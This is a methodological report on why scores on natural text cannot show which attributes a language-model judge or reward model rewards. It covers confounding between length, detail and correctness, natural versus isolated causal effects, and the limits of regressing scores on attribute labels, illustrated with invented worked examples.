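# Correlated text attributes and the identifiability of a language-model evaluator's criteria

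## Why scores on natural text do not show what an evaluator rewards

An evaluator is a language model that scores a text or picks the better of two. Developers use evaluators to compare chatbots and to train new ones, and education software increasingly uses them to mark essays. Some evaluators are prompted judges, which are general-purpose models that receive an instruction, a question and one or two answers, and reply with a grade or a choice. Others are reward models, which developers train only to score. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) describes a reward model as a function that takes a query and a response and returns a single number for the response's helpfulness. Developers usually train reward models on records of which answers people preferred.

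An attribute is any describable property of a text, such as its length, level of detail, politeness or correctness. A criterion is an attribute that the evaluator responds to when it scores a text. An attribute can correlate with high scores without being a criterion, because it tends to occur in the same texts as one. *SteerRM* (2026) lists length, verbosity, politeness and formatting among the superficial attributes that produce spurious correlations of this kind in reward models.

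Observational attribution is the easiest way to look for an evaluator's criteria. The evaluator scores existing texts, and researchers check which attributes predict the scores. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *JudgeProfile* with 50,013 pairs of answers from 17 public sources. They had 21 judges choose the better answer in each pair and also compare the pair on 87 attributes, one at a time. For each judge, they then fitted weights that predict its overall choices from its attribute comparisons. They say that the weights describe a judge's behaviour and not its internal computation, which leaves open whether an attribute with a large weight is a criterion.

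MultiPref is a public collection of human preferences between chatbot answers. *BA-DPO* (2026) reports that when one answer was at least 1.5 times as long as the other, annotators who had a preference chose the longer one 73% of the time. The longer answers may also have been better, so this figure does not show that the annotators, or any reward model fitted to their choices, favor length itself.

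### Why attributes rise and fall together

Some attributes of text are correlated because of how language works. For example, adding detail takes more words. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) estimated the information in GPT-4's answers by conditional entropy (roughly, how unpredictable an answer remains once the question is known) and found that this estimate rose with word count. The models in the study are now old, but there is little reason to expect newer ones to add detail without adding length.

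Other attributes correlate because of who wrote the text. Someone who knows a subject well tends to get the facts right, cover more of the subject and organise the answer better. *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties* (Pryzant, Card and colleagues, 2020) treats such correlations as normal. A writer's politeness, for example, typically correlates with the topic, brevity and sentiment of the text, and all of these affect the reader. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* points out that machine-written texts with factual errors may also have other undesirable attributes.

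Answers from trained chatbots tend to have several good qualities at once. *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Model and Physician-Generated Responses* (Vedder, Blank and colleagues, 2025) collected 200 questions about weight-loss surgery and had both GPT-4o and specialists answer them. GPT-4o's answers averaged 607 characters and the specialists' 262. Patients, who did not know the source, rated GPT-4o's answers as slightly clearer (4.8 against 4.6 out of 5), much more complete (4.5 against 3.4) and more empathetic (4.1 against 3.2). Some 65% of the patients preferred GPT-4o's answers and 18.5% preferred the specialists'. The preference could come from any of these differences, or from several at once. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* found more validation, structure, praise for seeking help and biomedical information in chatbot answers than in physicians', and raters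 scored the chatbot higher for both quality and empathy. Such studies often do not measure correctness. *Comparison of Emotional Content in Text Responses From Physicians and AI Chatbots*, for example, reports longer and more detailed chatbot answers without checking whether the added detail was right.

*Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (Asthana, Saksena and Sahu, 2026) reports a full set of correlations from its benchmark. Three AI research agents each responded to 70 tasks, and former consultants graded each of the 210 responses from 0 to 3 on five scales. The paper calls these scales criteria, but this report calls them attributes.

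| | Data integrity | Analytical rigor | Relevance | Execution precision | Format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data integrity | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| Analytical rigor | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Relevance | 0.54 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Execution precision | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| Format | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 1.00 |

The ten distinct correlations range from 0.45 to 0.74 and average about 0.60. (The appendix labels them Pearson correlations, the main text Spearman.) Even the weakest, between accurate data and a presentable format, is moderate. Total failures account for part of the correlation. One agent, o3-deep-research, received 35 zeros, all on the same seven responses, which scored zero on every scale.

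The graders may account for another part of the correlation. One expert graded each response on all five scales, so a good or bad overall impression could have influenced every grade. In educational measurement, this is called halo, meaning correlation among a rater's sub-scores beyond what the writers' real abilities explain. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) found the same ambiguity in scores for student essays. Sub-scores correlated at 0.54 to 0.74 for trained human raters on one collection and at 0.48 to 0.79 for language-model judges on another. The paper attributes most of this to students who write well in several respects at once, and warns that the raw correlations alone are not evidence of halo. It did find some halo, however. When six of the language-model judges scored each dimension in a separate call, the correlation that remained after allowing for essay quality roughly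 halved, from a median of 0.31 to 0.16.

Such correlations also change from one collection to the next. *HelpSteer2* (2024) presents a collection of answers that annotators rated on several attributes, for training reward models. Helpfulness in this collection correlates 0.94 with correctness and 0.06 with verbosity, compared with 0.85 and 0.26 in the earlier HelpSteer collection. The paper interprets the drop for verbosity as a sign that annotators had become less swayed by it. But it attributes a similar drop for coherence, from 0.63 to 0.50, to the answers themselves, which stronger models wrote and which were mostly coherent. Either explanation could fit either drop, and the correlations cannot show which is right. In *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages*, longer replies from clinicians earned higher satisfaction (a standardised coefficient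 of 0.23), while among AI replies, which were nearly six times as long on average, the coefficient was 0.10 and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The difference between the coefficients may be partly chance. Still, an analyst who had only the clinicians' replies would have reached a different conclusion about what the raters reward than one who had only the AI replies.

### One hundred answers and two evaluators

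In an invented example, 100 answers are each either long or short and either correct or wrong, in the numbers below. The correlation between length and correctness is 0.6, the same as the average in the consulting benchmark. Evaluator A gives 1 point to a correct answer and 0 to a wrong one, whatever the length. Evaluator B gives 1 point to a long answer and 0 to a short one, whatever the content.

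| Answers | Number | Score from A | Score from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and correct | 40 | 1 | 1 |
| Long and wrong | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Short and correct | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Short and wrong | 40 | 0 | 0 |

Under A, the 50 long answers average 0.8 and the 50 short ones 0.2, although A's scores do not depend on length. An analyst who had recorded only length would attribute the 0.6-point difference to length. An evaluator that gave 0.8 to every long answer and 0.2 to every short one, regardless of correctness, would produce the same averages.

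Suppose the analyst acts on the mistake and corrects A by subtracting 0.6 from the score of every long answer. A long correct answer now scores 0.4 and a short correct one scores 1, so the correction has introduced a bias against length that A did not have.

The analyst wanted to know the causal effect of length on the score. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2021) defines a causal effect as the difference between the same unit's outcomes with and without the treatment, averaged over units. Here each answer is a unit and length is the treatment, so the effect is the score of the long version minus the score of the short version, with correctness unchanged. This difference is 0 for every answer under A and 1 for every answer under B. The 0.6 gap under A arises entirely because 80% of the long answers are correct, compared with only 20% of the short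 ones.

Length and correctness are therefore confounded in this collection. They vary together, so the effect of one can be mistaken for the effect of the other. An analyst who has recorded both can separate their effects by comparing long with short answers among the correct ones, then among the wrong ones. A shows no gap between long and short answers in either group, while B shows a gap of 1 in both.

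That comparison depends on the 20 mixed answers, the long wrong ones and the short correct ones, because A and B disagree only on those. Among the other 80 answers, every long one is correct and every short one is wrong, so A and B give identical scores. An evaluator that gave half a point for each attribute, or one that gave a point only to answers with both, would also give the same scores. No analysis of those 80 scores can show which of these evaluators produced them.

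The mixed answers supply overlap, the condition that every combination of the other attributes occurs both with and without the attribute under study. Overlap is easy to check with only two attributes but quickly becomes scarce as their number grows. The consulting benchmark's five scales, with four grades each, allow 1,024 combinations, and its 210 responses can fill at most 210 of them. The 87 attributes in the study by Cao and colleagues allow more than 10²⁶ patterns of which answer in a pair has more of each attribute, but the study has only 50,013 pairs. Any attribution on that scale must rely on an assumption, such as that the attributes contribute separately and their contributions add up.

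### Imprecise estimates and unidentifiable effects

Confounding can cause two problems. More data fixes only one of them, imprecision, and collecting enough can be expensive. Real scores are noisy. If each score in the example varies randomly with a standard deviation of 0.4, the comparison within the correct and the wrong answers estimates the effect of length with a standard error of about 0.10. Ten thousand answers in the same proportions would reduce that to 0.01. If only two of the 100 answers were mixed, one of each type, the correlation would rise to 0.96 and the standard error to about 0.29, and the analyst would need roughly 800 answers to get back to 0.10.

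If the data contain no mixed answers (long and wrong, or short and correct), the effect of length is not identifiable. A quantity is identifiable when unlimited data of the given kind, together with stated assumptions, would determine it uniquely. When every answer is either long and correct or short and wrong, eight million answers cannot distinguish A from B any better than 80 can. Scoring each answer again does not help, because it only averages out the evaluator's own noise. That noise is often modest. In the essay study, Sunkavalli estimated that one or two calls per essay were enough for each of his twelve judges to reach a conventional standard of consistency.

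*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) describes a related limit on learning rewards from preferences. Many reward functions explain the same preference data equally well, whatever the sample size, so a feature that does not affect quality can be indistinguishable from one that does. The paper's analysis has to assume that features such as length and politeness are never so closely correlated that they amount to a single measurement across the texts at hand. In the example, this means assuming that some mixed answers exist.

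They also tested what can happen when developers adjust for one attribute but not the attributes correlated with it. They trained a small language model against a reward model and subtracted a length penalty from the reward. The answers became shorter, as intended, but the model also became overconfident and lost accuracy on open-ended trivia questions, which did not happen when they trained without the penalty.

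### What free access to the evaluator changes

Studies of human readers face a problem that studies of language-model evaluators largely avoid. Feder and colleagues give the example of an online forum whose users can mark their posts with a male or a female icon. Each post appears with only one icon, so nobody can observe how many likes it would have drawn with the other. Experience also confounds the comparison if experienced users are the ones who change the default icon and they also write more popular posts.

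An analyst can have an evaluator score both the long and the short version of an answer, in separate calls so that neither reading affects the other. The analyst chooses which texts are read, so readers' own choices don't affect the comparison. The analyst can also keep the question, instruction and model version the same throughout. Sunkavalli found that one version update of a judge lowered its scores for the same essays by 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. An analyst who scored long essays before that update and short ones after it would have mistaken the effect of the update for an effect of length. Holding these conditions fixed can keep factors outside the text from confounding the score.

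Fong and Grimmer point out in *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments* that, in experiments on people, even when researchers randomly assign texts to readers, another feature of the texts may be correlated with the one under study and produce the effect. Of the 29 survey experiments with text that they reviewed from two leading political science journals, 66% had designs open to this problem. Sending every text to the same evaluator handles differences among readers better than random assignment does, but it does not address differences among texts. An analyst also cannot change an answer's politeness or length directly, only its wording, and new wording may alter several attributes at once.

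Hu and colleagues tried to separate length from information by joining three copies of GPT-4's answer, which tripled its length and added no information. A GPT-4 judge preferred the original more often than not, so it was not rewarding length alone. Length may still have had an effect, because the tripled answer was also repetitive, and a penalty for repetition could have hidden a reward for length.

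## What the effect of one attribute means, and when it can be identified

"The effect of politeness on the score" can mean several quantities, which may differ in size and even in sign. An analyst therefore has to choose an estimand, the exact quantity a study aims to estimate, before asking whether any data can identify it. The choice depends on whether politeness means what the writer intended or what a reader perceives, and on what happens to the rest of the text when politeness changes.

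### What writers intend and what readers perceive

Pryzant and colleagues use the example of complaints to a company. A customer decides whether to be polite and writes the complaint, and an employee reads it and decides how quickly to respond. The writer effect is the change in response time from telling customers to write politely. The reader effect is the change from an employee perceiving the complaint as polite. If Y is the response time, E is an average, and "do" marks a variable that someone sets instead of merely observing, the effects are:

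writer effect = E[Y; do(intended = 1)] − E[Y; do(intended = 0)]

reader effect = E[Y; do(perceived = 1)] − E[Y; do(perceived = 0)]

The writer effect is hard to estimate from existing complaints because customers who intend to be polite may also write more briefly or more eloquently, and an analyst cannot list and record every such difference. The reader effect looks easier to estimate because the employee knows the complaint only through its text, which the analyst also has. Pryzant and colleagues prove that adjusting for the text identifies the reader effect, provided that the text accounts for all confounding between perception and response. If readers also perceive exactly what writers intend, the reader effect equals the writer effect. This second condition fails if, for example, an employee reads a customer's sarcastic thanks as polite.

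To study an evaluator, an analyst can experiment on the writer by having a language model answer the same questions with and without an instruction to be polite, then comparing the scores. This requires no record of the texts' other attributes, but it measures the effect of the instruction on one particular writer. A model told to be polite may also write longer answers or hedge more, and the difference in scores includes the effects of those changes. In Pryzant and colleagues' causal diagram, politeness only correlates with the writer's other choices, so telling a customer to be polite doesn't change them. A developer deciding whether to add "be polite" to a chatbot's instructions would want to include the side effects, while an analyst looking for the evaluator's criteria would want to exclude them.

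The reader effect is harder to define for an evaluator than for an employee. Perceiving politeness would have to correspond to some state inside the model, and scores alone do not reveal that state. Fong and Grimmer avoid this problem, even for human readers, by defining an attribute as a property of the text. They argue that a writer's intentions can affect the outcome only through the text. If some readers overlook an attribute, the text still has it, and the measured effect is the effect on readers who sometimes overlook it.

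### Natural and isolated effects

Defining politeness by the text still leaves open what happens to the text's other attributes. Let Z be 1 for a text with the attribute under study and 0 for a text without it. Let B stand for everything else in the text that affects the score, and let Y(z, b) be the average score of a text with Z = z and B = b. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2023), in *TEXT-TRANSPORT*, define the natural effect, which in this notation is:

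natural effect = Σ_b Y(1, b) P(b | Z = 1) − Σ_b Y(0, b) P(b | Z = 0)

Here P(b | Z = 1) is the share of texts with the attribute that have other content b. Texts with the attribute and texts without it each keep the other content they usually have. When one evaluator scores every text, the natural effect is the average score of the texts with the attribute minus the average score of those without it.

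*Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, a later paper by the same three researchers, defines the isolated effect by giving both groups the same distribution of other content, here called Q:

isolated effect = Σ_b [Y(1, b) − Y(0, b)] Q(b)

The paper illustrates the difference with humor in film scripts. Funny scripts also tend to be more optimistic, so the natural effect of humor includes part of the effect of optimism. The isolated effect comes from comparing funny and unfunny scripts with the same mix of optimism and all other attributes.

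The analyst has to choose Q. The paper recommends either the mix of other content in the whole collection or the mix among the texts that have the attribute. The choice matters whenever the attribute's effect depends on the rest of the text. In the earlier example of 100 answers, evaluator A rewarded only correctness and evaluator B only length. Suppose an evaluator C gives a point only to answers that are both long and correct. The effects of length are then:

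| Evaluator | Natural effect | Isolated effect, mix of all answers | Isolated effect, mix of the long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Under C, length adds a point to a correct answer and nothing to a wrong one. Half of all answers and 80% of long answers are correct, so the average effect of length is 0.5 points across all answers and 0.8 across long ones. Both figures describe C accurately, so a report of "the" isolated effect is incomplete unless it states the mix of correct and wrong answers used for the average.

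The mix of the long answers also requires less of the data. Every kind of answer that occurs long must also occur short, but it does not matter if some kinds of short answer never occur long. With this mix, the natural effect splits exactly into two parts:

natural effect = isolated effect with Q(b) = P(b | Z = 1) + Σ_b Y(0, b) [P(b | Z = 1) − P(b | Z = 0)]

The sum on the right is the score difference the groups would show even if no text had the attribute. Under A, it accounts for the entire 0.6.

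In *TEXT-TRANSPORT*, Lin and colleagues prefer the natural effect. They argue that optimism nearly always occurs with positive emotion, so the effect of optimism without positive emotion may be hard to interpret. Their later paper argues for the isolated effect, using texts in which factual errors occur alongside inflammatory language. Someone who wants to reduce the harm from such texts has to know whether to address the errors, the language or both. Identifying an evaluator's criteria resembles the second case, because A's natural effect of length is 0.6 although length is not one of its criteria.

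The natural effect also depends heavily on the collection. If 80% of the short answers and 20% of the long ones were correct, A's natural effect of length would be −0.6. Lin and colleagues found that effects on readers' responses to hateful content differed significantly between comments from Reddit and Gab, another social media site. A developer who wants to predict scores for answers like those already in a collection can use the natural effect, and scores from that collection are enough to identify it. Identifying the isolated effect requires either further assumptions or texts constructed for the purpose.

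Studies of bias in judges usually try to measure an isolated effect, even when they don't use the term. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) defines scoring bias as a systematic difference between the scores of two inputs that differ only in surface attributes irrelevant to their meaning. To create such pairs for verbosity, the researchers had a language model add a few explanatory or transitional phrases to an answer. But an explanatory phrase may help a reader, so an evaluator that rewards clear explanation could produce the same score difference as one that rewards length.

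### Detail and the length that comes with it

The isolated effect is easiest to interpret when an attribute can change while everything else stays the same. Detail and length cannot easily be separated in this way, because additional facts take additional words. Suppose that an evaluator gives these scores to four answers to the same question:

| | 50 words | 100 words |
|---|---|---|
| Few facts | 5 | 4 |
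| Many facts | 6 | 8 |

Adding facts in the ordinary way turns the 50-word answer with few facts into the 100-word answer with many, and raises the score by 3 points. If the analyst holds length at 50 words, the gain is 1 point. The detailed answer then has to fit all its facts into half the space, and probably reads like notes. If the analyst holds length at 100 words, the gain is 4 points, because the less detailed answer needs padding to reach that length and loses a point for it. The three figures measure different effects, so none is a biased estimate of another. Only the 3-point gain is the effect of simply writing a more detailed answer.

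Fong and Grimmer advise analysts not to adjust for features that are consequences of the attribute under study. Their example is the effect of negative campaign advertisements. A negative advertisement usually has a negative tone, and even if someone wrote one with a positive tone, the tone would still be a consequence of the type of advertisement. They therefore count tone as part of what makes an advertisement negative rather than a confounder.

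By the same reasoning, an analyst who studies detail should let length vary with it, but one who studies length should hold detail fixed, because a writer can add words without adding facts. In the table, the extra 50 words lower the score by 1 point when the answer has few facts and raise it by 2 points when the answer has many.

This advice is hard to apply to text. In studies of people, a consequence usually comes later than its cause, but all the attributes of a text are fixed once its words are. The analyst has to decide which attributes are consequences of which by thinking about how people write. Fong and Grimmer's own analysis of Donald Trump's tweets contains a borderline case. They estimated that attacking the media or Hillary Clinton lowered a tweet's rating among Democrats by 45 points on a scale from −200 to 200. Suspecting that negative sentiment might explain this, they adjusted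 for whether a tweet was positive and got 34 points. But an attack has negative sentiment for much the same reason that a negative advertisement has a negative tone. Arguably, then, the 45-point estimate is the effect of attacking, and the 34-point estimate is the effect of attacking at a given level of sentiment. Both estimates support their conclusion that attacks were unpopular.

If length is allowed to vary with detail, an evaluator that rewards only length will also give higher scores to detailed answers, because they are usually longer. An analyst who suspects this also needs the effect of length with detail held fixed to rule it out.

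*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports a comparison of this kind for a different outcome, the gap between the scores that two Gemma judges gave to the same text. Length and features of style were the strongest observable correlates of that gap. A language model then shortened the 24 texts with the most unusual gaps to a median of about 69% of their original length, while keeping the technical claims and numbers. The gap changed by 0.02 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.21. Length therefore predicted the gap but had no sizeable effect on it. The result does not show whether either judge favors longer text, because the gap would stay the same if both judges favored it equally.

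The conclusion of a regression can also change with the variables the analyst holds fixed. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that judges' scores correlated with the length of the answers, but that the association effectively disappeared once the regression included reference scores from human raters. Human raters may also reward detail, or even length, so the regression shows only that the judges favored longer answers no more than the human raters did. Length may still have affected the judges' scores.

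### Measured and unmeasured attributes

Fong and Grimmer's framework sets out when a simple comparison of averages gives the isolated effect. It starts with a codebook function, a rule that returns 1 if a text has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't. The rule can be a set of instructions for human coders, a list of words or a trained classifier, as long as it uses only the text.

Egami, Fong and colleagues (2018) stress in *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* that there is no single correct codebook function. To record whether a candidate's biography describes a lawyer, for example, a researcher could look for the word "lawyer" alone or also for "attorney" and "law school". Each rule defines a slightly different attribute and so a slightly different effect. Similarly, an analyst could call an answer detailed if it contains at least five separate facts, or if a language model labels it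 detailed.

This freedom makes it easy to find effects by accident, because an analyst who tries many definitions of "detailed" on the same scores may settle on one that happens to fit the noise. Egami and colleagues recommend dividing the texts at random, using one part to develop the codebook and the other only to estimate effects. The analyst can also test the final definition by having the evaluator score new texts.

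Many other attributes of the text may affect the response without the analyst having measured them. Fong and Grimmer represent these by a second function, which the analyst does not know. Its value for a text is the B in the formulas above. They define the average effect of the measured attribute as:

average effect = Σ_b [Y(1, b) − Y(0, b)] P(b)

This is the isolated effect with the mix of the whole collection. Their estimator is the difference in means, which is the average response to texts with the attribute minus the average response to texts without it. Four assumptions connect the two:

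1. *No interference.* A reader's response depends only on the text that this reader received, and not on the texts that other readers received.
2. *Random assignment of texts.* Which text a reader receives is independent of how that reader would respond to it, and every text has some chance of reaching a reader.
3. *A sufficient description, with overlap.* Texts with the same measured and unmeasured attributes receive the same response on average. Every combination of unmeasured attributes also occurs both with and without the measured one. (Fong and Grimmer refer to this second condition as common support.)
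4. *No confounding within the text.* Either the unmeasured attributes are independent of the measured one, or they do not affect the average response.

Under these assumptions, the difference in means consistently estimates the average effect (Proposition 1 of their paper). The formula for the natural effect, which the difference in means estimates when assignment is random, shows why. If the unmeasured attributes are independent of the measured one, P(b | Z = 1) and P(b | Z = 0) both equal P(b), and the formula becomes the one for the average effect. If the unmeasured attributes do not affect the response, neither Y(1, b) nor Y(0, b) changes with b, so it doesn't matter how common each b is in either group.

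The earlier framework of Egami and colleagues assumes that texts with the same coded attributes receive the same average response, so it does not allow for unmeasured attributes that affect the response. They describe how easily a stricter form of this assumption could fail. Two biographies might both say that a candidate served in the military, while only one adds that the candidate was dishonorably discharged. A codebook that records only military service would give both biographies the same code.

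### Why random assignment of texts is not enough

Fong and Grimmer use an invented study of campaign advertisements to show the role of the last assumption. The measured attribute is whether an advertisement is negative, and the outcome is the share of its readers who vote. The only unmeasured attribute is whether the advertisement focuses on policy. Each person reads one randomly chosen advertisement.

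| Advertisement | Share of all texts | Turnout among readers |
|---|---|---|
| Not negative, not about policy | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Not negative, about policy | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Negative, not about policy | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Negative, about policy | 0.10 | 0.39 |

Negativity lowers turnout by 0.05 when the advertisement is not about policy (0.35 − 0.40) and by 0.11 when it is (0.39 − 0.50). Half of all the advertisements are about policy, so the average effect is:

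0.5 × (−0.05) + 0.5 × (−0.11) = −0.08

A researcher who has not recorded policy focus can only compare average turnout between readers of negative advertisements and readers of the others. Of the negative advertisements, 75% are not about policy and 25% are, so average turnout is 0.75 × 0.35 + 0.25 × 0.39 = 0.36. Of the others, one third are not about policy and two thirds are, so the average is (1/3) × 0.40 + (2/3) × 0.50 = 0.467. The difference in means is −0.107, about a third larger in magnitude than the true effect.

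The extra 0.027 arises because advertisements about policy raise turnout, and a smaller share of the negative ones are about policy. Random assignment ensures that readers of negative advertisements resemble the other readers in age, party and everything else, but it does not make the advertisements themselves alike. Adding a million readers would make the estimate more precise but leave it at −0.107.

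Changing either of the conditions that cause the problem removes it. If 60% of the advertisements in both groups are about policy and turnout is as in the table, the average effect and the difference in means are both −0.086. If the shares are as in the table but policy focus has no effect on turnout, both figures are −0.05.

The estimate in the main example has a modest error and the right sign, but neither is guaranteed. Under evaluator A, for example, the whole 0.6-point difference in means for length is error.

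### Aliasing in published experiments

Many experiments with texts use only one text for each condition, so every attribute that differs between the texts changes together with the attribute of interest. Fong and Grimmer call this aliasing. They discuss a 2016 experiment by Valenzuela and Michelson on whether appeals to ethnic identity persuade people to vote. The control group received a message about recycling. Only the message with the ethnic appeal urged people to vote and gave the month of the election. It also concerned a benefit for one group, whereas recycling benefits the public. Recording these differences does not make it possible to separate their effects, because no message has one of them without the others.

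To see how common such designs are, Fong and Grimmer examined 51 articles that used texts as treatments and appeared in the *American Journal of Political Science* or the *American Political Science Review* between 2015 and 2019.

| Type of experiment | Articles | Possible aliasing | One text per condition | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 29 | 66% | 97% | 62% |
| Field | 13 | 54% | 77% | 46% |
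| Conjoint | 5 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Laboratory | 4 | 75% | 100% | 75% |

These percentages correspond to 29 of the 51 articles having possible aliasing. Most of the studies therefore depended on assuming that the aliased attributes had no effect on readers. The published effects may still be right, since aliasing does no harm when that assumption holds. None of the conjoint experiments, in which researchers vary several attributes of a description independently, had possible aliasing, although all of them used one text per condition.

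Even without aliasing, a study that uses one text per condition measures the attribute's effect only in combination with whatever else those texts contain. In the advertising example, a researcher who used a single pair of advertisements about policy would find an effect of −0.11, and one whose pair was not about policy would find −0.05. To apply either result to advertisements in general, the researcher would have to assume that the effect does not depend on the rest of the text. Fong and Grimmer recommend writing many versions of each condition instead.

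Aliasing can also occur in studies that use thousands of texts, if the researchers change every text in the same way. To test whether judges favor appeals to authority, *Inside the Unfair Judge* had a language model insert a plausible academic citation and reference into each answer. This also made the answers longer and made them appear to offer more evidence. More pairs edited this way would give a more precise estimate of the combined effect but would not separate its parts.

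### The assumptions when the reader is an evaluator

An analyst can satisfy the assumptions about readers by having the same evaluator score every text, each in a separate call. Fong and Grimmer could not ensure that these assumptions held in their study of Trump's tweets, which used ratings from the polling company YouGov. The respondents probably also saw other tweets by Trump, and news coverage of them, outside the survey. Fong and Grimmer also had to assume that YouGov had not chosen tweets for people according to their likely reactions.

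These advantages disappear if the analyst is careless. If one prompt contains ten answers to grade, each answer's score may depend on the other nine. When a judge compares two answers, its choice depends on both, so the analyst has to treat the pair as a single text.

The description B has to include everything that the evaluator responds to and still be general enough for texts with and without the attribute to share it. Letting B be the whole text would make the description sufficient, because the average score depends only on the text when the model and instructions are fixed. But overlap would then fail for every text, since each text either has the attribute or lacks it, and no value of B would occur both with and without the attribute. The more the evaluator responds to small differences in wording, the harder it is to satisfy both requirements.

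An analyst who can run the evaluator on new text can address some failures of overlap. If a collection has no short correct answers, the analyst can write some and have the evaluator score them, which is impossible with past scores alone. Other combinations cannot be written. For example, an evaluator may respond to whether an answer's citations are accurate, but an answer without citations cannot have accurate ones. For such cases, Fong and Grimmer suggest either measuring the second attribute and adjusting for it, or making it part of the treatment. With the second option, the estimand becomes the effect of including citations of the usual accuracy.

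The assumption of no confounding within the text is still the hardest to meet. Sending the same texts to the evaluator again does not change which attributes occur together in them. An analyst also cannot make the measured attribute independent of every other attribute that someone could describe. Fong and Grimmer show this by inventing an unmeasured attribute that matches the measured one except in 20% of the texts in each group, which get the opposite label. The invented attribute is correlated with the measured one and also appears to affect the response. The assumption can therefore apply only to the attributes that actually affect readers' responses, and the analyst does not have a list of those.

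They suggest looking first for attributes that are common in the texts and likely to affect the outcome, because rare or inconsequential ones cause little error. They also point out that every possible confounder of this kind is somewhere in the text, which is an advantage over other observational research. If a critic suggests that polite answers score well because they are longer, the analyst can count the words. In a study of people's incomes or health, the missing variable may be one that nobody recorded.

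This advantage is greater with an evaluator. An analyst who suspects that an attribute matters can write texts that vary it and check whether the scores change. If they don't, the analyst can reasonably stop worrying about that attribute, at least for texts of that kind. A researcher studying people would need to recruit new participants for each check. In both cases, someone has to think of the attribute first.

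### Conditioning on the whole text

If every confounder is in the text, adjusting for the entire text might appear to remove all confounding at once. This is what the result of Pryzant and colleagues seems to promise. If W is the text and E_W is an average over texts, their formula for the reader effect is:

reader effect = E_W { E[Y | perceived = 1, W] − E[Y | perceived = 0, W] }

For each text, the formula compares the average response when readers perceive the text as polite with the average response when they perceive it as not polite. Fong and Grimmer object that this comparison is undefined if politeness is a property of the text. Each text is then either polite or not polite, so one of its two averages has no cases. More data would not help, because a less polite version of a complaint would be a different text.

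One possible defense is that perception can vary even when the text does not. If the same complaint seems polite to one employee and curt to another, both averages exist. But this conflicts with Pryzant and colleagues' other assumption, that readers perceive what writers intend. Readers have only the words to go on, so if their perceptions are always right, the same complaint must seem equally polite to every reader. The defense also helps little with evaluators, because a fixed model with fixed instructions varies much less between readings than a group of employees does.

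A better reply is to adjust for a reduced summary of the text. Suppose the summary of a complaint records only its subject and the amount of money in dispute. Many complaints will share a summary, some polite and others not, so both averages exist. Pryzant and colleagues do something similar. They adjust for a representation, a numerical summary of the text produced by a small language model. *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explicitly assumes that the confounding features are an unknown function of the text and have far fewer dimensions than the text.

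The reply makes the effect well defined, but the estimate is correct only with the right summary. A summary can leave out much of the text and still determine whether the attribute is present, which violates overlap. For example, a summary that includes an answer's word count determines whether the answer is long. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* argues that overlap is reasonable to assume because any representation leaves out part of the text, but this does not follow in general, and the paper also warns that detailed representations can come close to violating overlap. A summary can also leave out too much. If it omits correctness, an analyst who used it to study evaluator A would again mistake the reward for correct answers for an effect of length.

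## What regression weights on correlated attributes recover

The most common way to look for an evaluator's criteria is to label each text on a list of attributes, regress the evaluator's scores on the labels, and read the weights as criteria. The analyst then knows exactly which attributes the analysis adjusts for, which is hard to know with a numerical summary of the whole text. If x₁ to x_K are a text's labels on K attributes, the equation is:

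score = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b_K x_K + error

The analyst chooses the weights that minimize the sum of squared errors. When the evaluator chooses between two answers instead of scoring one, each x becomes the difference between the answers on one attribute. Logistic regression then converts the weighted sum into the probability that the evaluator chooses the first answer.

Suppose the evaluator adds up separate contributions, the list contains everything it responds to, and the labels are accurate. Then b₁ is the change in the score when x₁ rises by one unit and everything else stays the same. This is the isolated effect for any mix of other content the analyst chooses. In practice, lists are incomplete, labels contain errors, and attributes can be too closely correlated for the available data to separate them.

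### The lens model and its correlated cues

Psychologists used this method on people long before anyone applied it to language models. In Egon Brunswik's mid-twentieth-century lens model, a person judges something that cannot be observed directly, such as an illness, from cues that can, such as symptoms. Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, write the model as J = β₀ + Σ βᵢCᵢ, where J is the judgment, the Cs are cues and the βs are the person's weights. Researchers estimate these weights by regressing one person's judgments of many cases on the cues, a procedure called policy capturing. Fitting the same equation to the true outcomes gives the weights that would have predicted best, so researchers can see which cues the person overweights or neglects.

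Weller and Barkett used policy capturing to compare ten language models with the European Court of Human Rights. They took 1,000 of the court's decisions on the right to a fair trial, described each case by 45 yes-or-no cues, and had the models decide the cases. They then fitted one set of weights to the court's decisions and one to each model's. The cosine similarity between a model's weights and the court's, which is 1 when they are proportional, ranged from −0.21 to 0.84. Weller and Barkett treat the weights as a proxy for the decision process and argue that a model can reach the court's decisions while weighting the cues differently.

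Correlated cues were a problem for this research from the start. Brunswik considered them a normal feature of the world that often lets people use one cue when another is missing, and he wanted experiments to keep the natural correlations. But when two cues are strongly correlated, someone who relies on one makes nearly the same judgments as someone who relies on the other. Many later researchers invented cases in which the cues varied independently. This made the weights easier to estimate, but some of the cases were unlike any the judges would meet at work.

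### Leaving out a criterion

Suppose that an evaluator's score is simply a text's correctness, and that length correlates with correctness at 0.9. All three quantities are in standard deviations, so each has a variance of 1. An analyst who has labelled only length gets this slope:

slope = cov(length, score) / var(length) = 0.9 / 1 = 0.9

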